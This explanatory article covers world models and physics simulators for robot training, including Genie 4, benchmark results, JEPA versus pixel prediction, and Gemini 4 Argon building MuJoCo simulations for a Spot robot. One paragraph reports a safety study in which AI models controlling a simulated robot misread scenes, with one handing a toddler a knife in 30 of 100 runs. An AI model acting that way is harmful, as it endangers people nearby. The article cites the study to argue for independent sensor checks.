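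Genie 3 scored 61.5 on mechanics in *WorldRoamBench* (2026), compared with 45.5 for a model called Happy Oyster and less than 8 for every open-source model. The benchmark covers long walks through generated worlds and checks, among other things, whether solid objects stay solid. Genie 3 may well have been the best interactive model at basic mechanics while still failing to simulate a row of falling dominoes reliably.

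Anyone with API access to Genie 4 could test it fairly easily. The code for WMEval is public, and a test needs only a starting frame and a list of commands that the model's controls support.

### Pretty pictures and useful predictions

A robot may not need perfect physics if the predictions are good enough to help it choose what to do. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores world models by how often an agent using them completes its task in a conventional simulator. The agent proposes several plans, and the world model generates a video of each. The agent carries out the plan whose video looks best, observes the result and plans again.

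| Task | Agent alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a hidden or awkwardly placed object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The robot arm gained four successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be luck. When Zhang and colleagues started with a weaker policy, the best world model raised its success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%. This large gain only brought the weaker policy level with the better policy alone.

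Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual quality matters less than controllability, which is how well the predicted views match what the agent would actually see after each action. The agent identified 61.0% of objects with the help of Stable Video Diffusion trained on recorded actions, compared with 58.3% for Wan 2.1, which is nine times as large but hadn't had that training.

The best result in the table's first row came from Runway Gen4, which took only text instructions and had no extra training.

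Text may be enough for an action as simple as turning left. The controllability measure also compares pictures, so the score reflects general prediction accuracy as well as how well the model follows commands.

Still, other work supports the main conclusion. In *WorldArena* (2026), Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best-looking videos but did little better on the measures specific to robots. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains how this can happen: a model can fail to follow a command and still produce a smooth, realistic video. It proposes measuring the requested and actual movement in the same units. If the command is to move the gripper 10 centimetres left, the test should check how many centimetres the gripper moved in the video. Genie 4's greater realism is therefore a weak reason to expect it to be more useful for robots than Genie 3.

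### What a picture leaves out

Suppose two robot fingers lift a 0.5-kilogram object by pressing on its sides. Friction at each finger can support at most μN, where N is the force with which the finger presses. The two fingers together have to support the object's weight, mg, so

N ≥ mg / (2μ)

If the friction coefficient is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If it is 0.25, perhaps because the surface is slightly oily, each must press with at least 9.8 newtons. The two objects may look the same in a photograph, so a model that starts from the photograph cannot determine which grip will hold.

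Video can reveal friction once an object slides, because an object sliding on a level table decelerates at μg, whatever its mass. But the robot has to choose its grip before it sees the object slip.

Mass is harder to measure because video shows only motion, and acceleration is force divided by mass. If every mass and every force in a scene doubled, the video would look the same. A viewer or a world model can infer from past examples that a bowling ball is heavy, but neither can tell a full carton of milk from an empty one if a person lifts both at the same speed.

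Force is sometimes visible as a dent. A finger pressing with 9.8 newtons on foam that compresses by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons sinks in by about a millimetre. In a 720p image spanning the width of a one-metre table, that is just over one pixel. On a surface ten times as stiff, the dent is about an eighth of a pixel.

A simulator could represent this uncertainty by having the object slip in some runs and stay in the grip in others, much as engineers randomise friction in a physics engine. If the model nearly always shows the object staying in the grip, a policy trained in it won't learn that grip force matters.

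The frame rate also hides physics that happens between frames. At 24 frames a second, one frame lasts 42 milliseconds, or about 20 of MuJoCo's default 2-millisecond steps. Suppose a person hands the robot the oily object and lets go while each finger is pressing with only 4.9 newtons. Friction then supports half the weight, and the object accelerates downward at 4.9 m/s². It slides a quarter of a millimetre in 10 milliseconds, 4 millimetres in one frame and nearly 4 centimetres in three frames.

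A real robot with fast force sensors could tighten its grip within those 10 milliseconds. In a world that updates 24 times a second, the whole event falls between two frames, so a policy can't practise the correction there. Small time steps don't guarantee accuracy, though, since the physics engines still make errors on sudden impacts.

### Which tasks suffer most

Bad physics affects navigation and instruction following least, because the agent mainly needs a stable layout and recognisable objects. These tasks showed the clearest gains in World-in-World. SIMA 2 improved at finding things in Genie 3 worlds, and Ctrl-World helped a real arm most when the difficulty was choosing the right object. Layout drift is a bigger problem for these tasks than wrong friction, since a doorway that moves can ruin a route.

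Pick and place comes next. A firm grip makes many simulation errors harmless. For example, a gripper that always presses with 20 newtons will lift the half-kilogram object whether or not it is oily. This probably helps explain why DeepMind's Veo simulator could rank policies on such tasks despite its mistakes with contact. The safety margin disappears with an egg because it breaks if the robot squeezes harder.

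Insertion leaves much less room for error. Inserting a peg with 0.1 millimetres of clearance requires accuracy of about an eighth of a pixel in that 720p picture, and whether the peg jams depends on friction and the direction of the force. WMPO trained a real robot to fit a piece over a stick with 5 millimetres of clearance, and even with that much room the improvement could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues list contact, friction and the way parts deform under pressure among the things that current world models often fail to capture.

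Cloth and liquids are about as difficult, and physics engines also handle them poorly. Wang and colleagues left fabric and foam out of their tests of video models because the models still struggle with objects that change shape, but the physics engines also made some of their worst errors on these materials. Hu and colleagues found that world models failed to preserve basic properties of a liquid's motion. The accuracy needed depends on the task. DreamGen's generated clips helped robots learn to fold and wipe, where a slightly wrong wrinkle does little harm, but a robot that has to pour exactly 50 millilitres needs much more accurate physics.

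Walking and balance are probably the skills most sensitive to errors in simulated physics, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The studies of Veo, DreamGen and Ctrl-World covered arm and hand tasks, and there seems to be no published case of a robot learning to balance in generated video. By contrast, four-legged robots trained in physics engines can cross rough ground.

Balance is difficult because a small lean grows quickly. If a standing robot is modelled as a stiff pole with its mass one metre above the ground, a lean of 1 degree from rest grows to about 11 degrees in one second without correction. The robot has to correct small errors early, and the best information for this comes from joint sensors and the pressure under its feet. A picture of a foot on the floor doesn't show how much weight the foot is carrying.

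### The dispute over predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that predicting pixels is the wrong way to learn how the world works, because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable or irrelevant. If a cup slips by 4 millimetres in the 720p picture, its edge moves by about 5 pixels, while a tree blowing outside the window might change 90,000. A model that has to predict every pixel therefore uses much of its capacity on details like the movement of leaves. *A Survey* (2025) notes that LeCun still considers visual experience important for world models.

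LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers. A second network then predicts the numbers for the next image instead of the image itself. If the details of the leaves are unpredictable, the encoder can learn to omit them.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the idea to robots. The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To use it, an engineer provides a picture of the desired result, such as a cup on a plate. The system looks for the actions a that minimise

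distance(P(E(current image), a), E(goal image))

where E is the encoder and P is the predictor. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories, where it picked up and placed objects without any further training. That is impressive with so little robot data, but picking and placing is fairly forgiving of bad physics. The encoder also sees the same pictures as any video model, so it can't tell how heavy the cup is either. And it may discard too much, for example if the gap between a finger and a cup is so small that it looks like noise.

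People who build generative models argue that predicting the next frame forces a model to learn physics. Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, present the argument that a model can't predict where a ball will be without some grasp of how balls move. They add that language models learned grammar just by predicting text, and they are optimistic that larger video models will learn much more physics. But they consider the question open, acknowledging the counterargument that a model that only observes may be unable to separate causes from coincidences.

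The results of Kang and colleagues count against relying on scale alone, at least for unfamiliar speeds and sizes. But Ctrl-World predicts images and still improved a real robot's performance, so pixel prediction can be useful for robotics. It also suits policy testing, because most of the policies engineers want to test take camera images as input, and a JEPA doesn't produce images. LeCun's objection seems stronger for a robot that plans its own movements than for a simulator that tests someone else's policy.

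The two approaches can also work together. The method that set the record score of 62.6 on Physics-IQ uses a latent world model, which predicts compressed representations as V-JEPA 2 does, to steer a video generator towards more plausible motion.

Another option is to leave the physics to an engine and use the video model only for appearance. *Mundo* (2026) tested this on 20 scenarios, such as drops, collisions and throws. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the objects' paths and the correct ones was less than 0.3 when video models received only text, and between 0.51 and 0.78 when a simulation guided the models. The comparison favours the guided models, because a physics engine also supplied the correct paths, but it shows that a video model can follow calculated motion much better than a description of it.

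Google research director Tejas Kulkarni expects more "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text that Genie receives as it runs, according to *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026). Code could then set a cup's mass and friction before Genie generates any frames, but Google hasn't shown Genie 4 following physics calculated by code.

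## Spot and the bin: practice in a physics engine built by an AI

An AI model can also write the whole physics simulation. On 13 October 2026, two weeks before the Genie 4 launch, Google showed Gemini 4 Argon building a small simulation of a pedal bin in MuJoCo, practising in it, and then having a real robot open the bin and drop in a can. The post, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), also describes the Scrabble experiment. Argon also wrote the captions for Genie 4's checkers scene, but in the bin demonstration its plan had to work on a physical machine.

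### Standing on three legs

The robot was Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics with 12 joints in its legs and six in its arm. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes an earlier demonstration, which grew out of a 2025 hackathon, in which an older Google model helped Spot tidy up shoes and soda cans in a house. The pedal makes the new job harder because Spot has to lift a foot to press it.

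Suppose Spot's feet are at the corners of a rectangle and its centre of mass is above the middle. If it lifts its front-right foot, the other three form a triangle whose longest side runs diagonally through the middle of the rectangle. The centre of mass is directly above that side, so a slight push would tip the robot over. Spot therefore has to lean back and to the left before it lifts the foot. If the rectangle is 80 centimetres long and 40 wide, moving the centre of mass 5 centimetres back and 5 to the left puts it 6.7 centimetres inside the triangle's edge. If Spot then reaches forwards with its arm, and the arm makes up an eighth of the robot's weight and moves 40 centimetres, that margin shrinks to 4.5 centimetres.

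In Google's video, Spot picks up a can and Argon checks the view from the wrist camera. Argon practises balancing on three legs in MuJoCo, with a digital twin of the bin that has moving parts. The real Spot then steps on the pedal and holds the can over the open bin. Argon checks that the hand is centred, and Spot lets go.

To build such a bin in MuJoCo, Argon has to give the lid and the pedal a hinge each and link their movements. It also has to choose dimensions and weights, and some of these matter much more than others. Suppose the pedal is a 20-centimetre lever that goes down 4 centimetres, which turns it by 11.5 degrees and opens the lid by 75 degrees. The lid turns 6.5 times as far as the pedal, so (ignoring friction) the pedal needs 6.5 times the torque. If the lid weighs half a kilogram and its centre of mass is 15 centimetres from the hinge, the foot has to press with

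F = 6.5 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 0.15 / 0.20 ≈ 24 newtons

If the real lid weighs twice as much, the force is 48 newtons, about an eighth of the weight of a 40-kilogram robot. Argon could therefore get the lid's weight badly wrong and the bin would still open. But if Argon placed the pedal 5 centimetres too far left, the robot's foot might miss it. The task suits an AI-built simulation because cameras can measure a pedal's position much better than a lid's weight.

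### Who checks the foot and the hand

The most important checks came from the person who wrote the prompt, which requires Argon to confirm in the front cameras that the target for the front-right foot is centred on the pedal before Spot steps down. Argon must also use two other agents, a "foot-verifier" and a "hand-verifier", to check the step and the hand's position in the bin before Spot releases the can. The prompt also refers to an existing "spot-mobile-manipulation skill", so Argon didn't have to work out how to operate Spot from scratch.

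These checks use the real scene, so they can catch a mistake in the simulated one. For example, if Argon misjudged where the pedal was, the camera image should show the foot target off centre. But if the verifiers are copies of Argon, they may misread the image in the same way.

Other models do make such mistakes. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models control of a simulated robot in six everyday scenarios and found that they often failed to understand their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. When the same situations were described in text, however, the models nearly always behaved well. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates are little guide to ordinary use. Still, the failures are a good reason to add a check that doesn't rely on a model's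 reading of a picture, such as a sensor that detects the pedal moving.

Rao presents the Spot run and a second demonstration as videos with their prompts, and gives no success rate for either. In the second, Argon has a robot arm stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. Argon can send the arm commands such as "move until contact". In the example, the arm appears to detect contact when it lags 12 millimetres behind its commanded position, and then to back off by 2 millimetres. Genie 4's pictures provide no equivalent measurement.

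The post reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical and spatial problems, which was higher than any other leading model. That score is relevant to planning where a robot should place its foot, but it doesn't measure how often the robot succeeds in placing it there.

### Simulations from cameras, videos and sketches

Real2Sim is Google's name for rebuilding real scenes as simulations. According to Rao, Argon can produce a "physically calibrated" simulation from a robot's camera feed, first-person video, or a sketch on paper. A sketch may show where the hinge goes, but unless it also includes the lid's weight, Argon has to estimate the weight or measure it later.

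Until recently, people did this work by hand, and it took a long time. *Agentic Real2Sim*, a similar system from July 2026, uses agents that understand both images and text to rebuild a scene from a recording of a robot handling objects. The agents recover the objects' shapes and positions, estimate their physical properties, and combine them with the cameras and the robot's movements in a simulation that runs. They also clean up faulty 3D models and make the coordinate systems of several programs agree.

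The most impressive example with Argon is a game of cornhole, in which players throw small bags at a hole in a sloping board. *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲* (何, 2026) describes how Argon watched videos of people playing, tracked their arm movements and converted them into movements of a robot's joints. It measured the board's position with the robot's cameras, built a physics simulation of the robot and the board, and practised there. Then it had a real Apollo 2 humanoid throw, watched where each bag landed, and adjusted the release point by a few centimetres. The robot eventually threw seven bags in a row into the hole. The process took hours, whereas building such a simulation by hand takes weeks.

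The adjustments on the real robot were probably essential. The distance a thrown object travels is roughly proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% error in speed causes about a 2% error in distance. On a 5-metre throw, that is 10 centimetres, and a standard cornhole hole is only 15 centimetres across. A simulation can teach the robot how to swing its arm, but it's unlikely to predict precisely enough when a cloth bag will leave the fingers.

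Seven successes in a row is meaningful evidence, but the sample is small. A robot that succeeds 65% of the time would get seven out of seven only about once in 20 sets of trials, so the true rate is probably higher than 65%, provided that Google didn't pick the streak out of a longer series.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder argues that this kind of practice is the future of robotics. He expects robots to develop as language models did, by imitating a huge number of examples and then learning by trial and error in simulation. He specifies traditional simulators that recreate real scenes. Even World Labs, better known for generating 3D worlds, has bought a simulation company called SceniX, and its *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) promotes the approach for both training and testing.

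### Practising on the robot itself

Rao also lists "iterative self-improvement on hardware" among Argon's uses. The cornhole adjustments are a simple case, a loop of throwing, looking, correcting, and throwing again. Other groups have published more numbers for similar loops.

In a system called PyRUA-REAL, agents running on models such as GPT-6 Astra write code for a robot, run it, and revise it after seeing what happened. They save what they learn as notes and reusable code. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91.1% on eight real manipulation tasks and 84.4% on 42 tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark.

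NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* describes several coding agents that try different ideas for improving a robot's policy and borrow from one another. The robot's software has a reset routine, in which the arm picks the object up and puts it back, and it calculates a reward from the camera images. Without these, a person would have to reset the table and judge each attempt, which is part of why practice on real robots is normally slow.

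If agents can learn this well on real robots, a team may need less simulation of any kind. But practice on hardware still happens in real time, and some attempts are too risky. A robot arm that fails to insert a plug can try again, but Spot could damage itself by falling while it learns to stand on three legs, which it can practice in MuJoCo without risk to the hardware.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

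A language model that can build a simulation may still be unable to control a robot in one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test of this ability, on 25 November. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a washing machine.

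For each task, a model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It can keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. The testers then score it on ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Every scored episode starts from a fresh copy of the files, so the model can't carry what it learns from one to the next. Full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer.

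| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Astra completed the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks in every scored episode. Its lead over the other two models is fairly convincing, but the difference between Fable 5.2 and Sol could easily be luck. The scores also overstate the robot's usefulness a little, because they give partial credit for unfinished tasks, and a partly loaded dishwasher is of little use. Astra's 39 unsuccessful episodes earned an average of about 26 points.

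Every model could walk to a goal without disturbing the packages on the way. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none had any laundry in the washing machine at the end. Five rounds of practice and the notes from them were not enough for these two tasks. The final scores alone don't show how much practice helped with the other tasks, since a model might have been able to play the piano without it.

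These failures are useful because they are visible in the simulator, whereas a captioned Genie 4 scene probably would not show them. AA-Robotics-Sim checks whether every piece is in the drum. In the coffee task, at least 150 millilitres of water have to pass through the dripper, with no more than 5% spilled. A program can check this exactly if the simulator tracks the water, but a judge watching a generated video has to guess. Simulated cloth is often inaccurate, though, so a real G1 might do better or worse with the laundry.

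Language models are also improving quickly at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the best policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks across five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed specifically to control robots.

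Playground reports that robots are still slow, that the smartest systems cost the most, and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. If progress since September continues, it projects that within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. That would be expensive for putting a can in a bin, even though it is cheap for an experiment. A team could reduce the cost by having the language model write and test a routine once, then running the finished code without the model.

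### The same bin in Genie 4

An engineer would need only a photograph and a sentence to start the bin task in Genie 4. That used to be a large advantage over a physics engine, but it is smaller now that Argon can build the simulation. 何 gives Argon's introductory prices as $2 per million input tokens (the pieces of text or image data that a model processes) and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a job that used a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $4. Argon can also leave out most of the room, including the curtains, because the robot touches only the floor, the can and the bin.

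The physics engine is better at simulating contact. An engineer can read off how hard Spot's foot presses the pedal and whether the foot slips. Genie 4 would need to accept Spot's joint commands before an engineer could try to measure either.

Genie 4 offers far more visual variety, with bins of many shapes in many different kitchens. How much this helps depends on what the robot is learning. Argon could already recognise a bin in a real camera image and used the simulation to practise balance, so grey boxes would have been enough. But a policy that learns directly from images might fail when it saw a bin in a colour it hadn't seen in training.

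People and soft materials are harder to build. An engineer can add a person to a MuJoCo scene, but someone has to program how that person moves. Genie 4 can show a child running up to the open bin, perhaps convincingly. Neither simulator is an obvious choice for a bin with a loose plastic bag in it, though Spot doesn't need an exact prediction of how the bag will crumple to drop a can in.

The physics engine is also better for repeatable tests. Argon could save the scene with Spot's foot just above the pedal, then try 100 slightly different foot positions from exactly the same start. It could also make the pedal a little stiffer or move it by a centimetre in each run, which is domain randomization on a small scale.

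Errors are also easier to correct in a physics engine. If the lid opens fully in simulation but only halfway in reality, an engineer can film the real bin, compare the angles of the pedal and lid, and change the link between them in the scene file. With Genie 4, she can rewrite the prompt, but she can't tell whether the new prompt has corrected the mechanism or just produced a different picture.

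A physics engine simulates only what its scene contains. If Argon fixes the bin to the floor, the simulated bin will never slide away when Spot steps on the pedal, however many times Spot practises. This mistake can be harder to find than a wrong weight because no number in the file looks wrong. Genie 4's training videos may include sliding bins, so it might generate a scene where the bin slides. An engineer could use Genie 4 to look for possible failures, then add the plausible ones to the physics simulation.

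Some developers expect learned simulators to make physics engines unnecessary. NVIDIA's DreamDojo learned from about 45,000 hours of first-person video, and it generates the next frame from an action signal without a physics engine. On a fruit-packing benchmark, success rates in DreamDojo had a correlation of 0.995 with real-world rates, according to atomsfrontier's *Randomize, Identify, or Dream*. But the benchmark covers one kind of task, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate success rates or realistic failures. The real-time version runs at only about 11 frames a second, which is slow for practising balance.

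### Calculated movement, generated pictures

A team can also combine the two kinds of simulator, using a physics engine to calculate what happens and a generative model to determine what it looks like. The engine runs the task first and can output, for every frame, the distance from the camera to each visible surface and the exact outline of the robot. The generative model then turns these into realistic video. DreamGen has to infer the robot's commands from video, but here they come from the engine.

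*RoboRender* (October 2026) works this way. Its video model receives the simulated depth video, a written description, and images of the robot cut out from the background. The depth video fixes the shapes and movements, while the description can turn a plain table into a wooden or marble one. Policies trained on the resulting clips ran on real robots without further training, and did significantly better than policies trained on the raw simulation or on conventional random textures. The tests included picking and placing, handling objects with moving parts, and tasks where the robot had to move around.

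NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer does the same kind of repainting. *Simulation and Human Mocap* outlines a process that starts with a person's demonstration, varies its movements in NVIDIA's Isaac simulator and discards the attempts that fail. Cosmos can then replace the simulator's textures with realistic images according to a prompt. Discarding failures before repainting makes sense because the simulator can check whether the task succeeded, and generating video of a failed attempt would waste computing time.

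The best measured result for such a hybrid is probably the 85.6% success rate on real robots in *DemoFoundry*, which came from making many repainted demonstrations with few resources.

Repainting doesn't correct the physics, and it can make the picture contradict it. Like a prompt for snow in a driving simulator, a prompt for a wet floor changes only how the scene looks. Spot's feet won't slip unless someone also lowers the friction in the engine. The repainting model may also depart from the depth video and draw the pedal slightly to one side, so the policy learns to step in the wrong place. If a policy practises in the repainted scene, it can't choose its next action until the model has produced the next frame. Recorded demonstrations are easier to make because their video doesn't have to be generated while the policy waits.

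Genie 4 has no documented way to receive depth video from an engine, so developers can't yet use it as the painter. It could be more useful in the reverse arrangement, where a robot takes a movement from a generated video and corrects it in an engine. *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (2025) presents PhysWorld, a system that reconstructs a physical scene from a single generated video. The robot then learns to reproduce the movement in that scene, using feedback from the simulated physics, and needs no real demonstrations. If a video showed Spot opening the bin without quite touching the pedal, the lid in the reconstructed scene would stay shut, and the robot would have to find a movement that opened it.
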